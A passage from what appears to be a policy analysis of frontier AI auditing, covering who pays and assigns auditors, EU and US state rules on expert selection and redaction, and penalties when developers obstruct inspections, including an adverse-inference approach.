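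Brundage and colleagues support a ban on payment by results but consider it insufficient, because an auditor may still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. They point to recurring problems in other industries where companies chose their own auditors. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees is usually large enough to threaten the firm's independence. There are so few frontier developers that a single contract could easily exceed that share of a specialist AI auditor's fees. For AAL-3 and above, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.

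One solution is for developers to pay into a common fund, from which a separate body pays the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues discuss separating payment from evaluation in this way, and criticise the present system, in which developers largely control what evaluators assess, who carries out the tests and what the public learns. The body that runs the fund should also assign the auditors. If developers chose them, auditors would still have the same reason to please developers.

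When the European Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model, it chooses them from an open call, a standing list or its scientific panel. Its rules require it to consider any contracts an expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object that an expert lacks independence or expertise, but the Commission decides. Many of the best-qualified people have worked with developers recently, so a strict policy on such work could leave the Commission with independent experts who know too little.

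Kalkar and colleagues report that under SB 813, passed in September 2026, California will certify evaluation organisations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers will not have to use them. Certification can exclude incompetent auditors, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one that qualifies.

### Who may redact

Redaction can undo an independent auditor's work. All three states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California and Illinois require developers to describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and to keep the removed text for five years.

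Illinois goes further and lets developers redact the copy of the audit report that officials receive. The auditor may therefore see evidence of a hidden run that the attorney general cannot, although a developer would break the law by redacting it merely to avoid embarrassment. Another clause exempts any unredacted reports the state holds from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. But the audit rules don't require developers to hand them over.

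It would be safer to give officials the full report and let the developer argue about what the public may see. The Commission handles its case files roughly this way. It holds the documents, asks the people who supplied them to identify business secrets, and decides what others may read. If officials held the full reports, the government would have more secrets to protect, and a leak could harm several developers at once. A state that cannot protect the full report could have an official read it at the developer's office, under the same restrictions Illinois permits for auditors.

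### What follows a refusal

A power to inspect is of little use if refusing an inspection has milder consequences than being caught falsifying evidence. Under American drug law, if a manufacturer delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in, the drugs from that plant are treated as adulterated and the company may not sell them. A manufacturer with falsified records therefore gains little by refusing inspection.

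An equivalent rule for AI would treat a model as untested if its developer obstructed the inspection, and forbid its release until the inspectors had finished. None of the four laws does this automatically. The EU comes closest, since the European Commission can fine a developer that does not give access to a model. In urgent cases, Commission rules also let it keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. But it must first have evidence of an apparent violation and a risk of serious damage, whereas the FDA can act on obstruction alone.

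An automatic ban would be harder to justify for a model already in use. A hospital or a power company may depend on it, and withdrawing it could do more harm than the missing evidence suggests keeping it would. Some refusals are also reasonable, for instance when inspectors ask for customers' private conversations unrelated to the test.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a narrower response borrowed from financial auditing. If a company withholds information without adequate justification, the auditor draws an adverse inference by assuming that the missing evidence would have been unfavourable. Suppose the developer of the virus test refuses to show inspectors its job scheduler. The regulator could then assume that the model had reached the expert baseline of 70% and require the safeguards that score would trigger, while leaving the rest of the product alone.

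The developer should be able to appeal quickly to someone independent, because inspectors can ask for too much. The order to preserve the disputed records should stay in force until the appeal is over, since a developer could otherwise use the delay to remove them. A third party that neither side controls should also hold a copy of the records.
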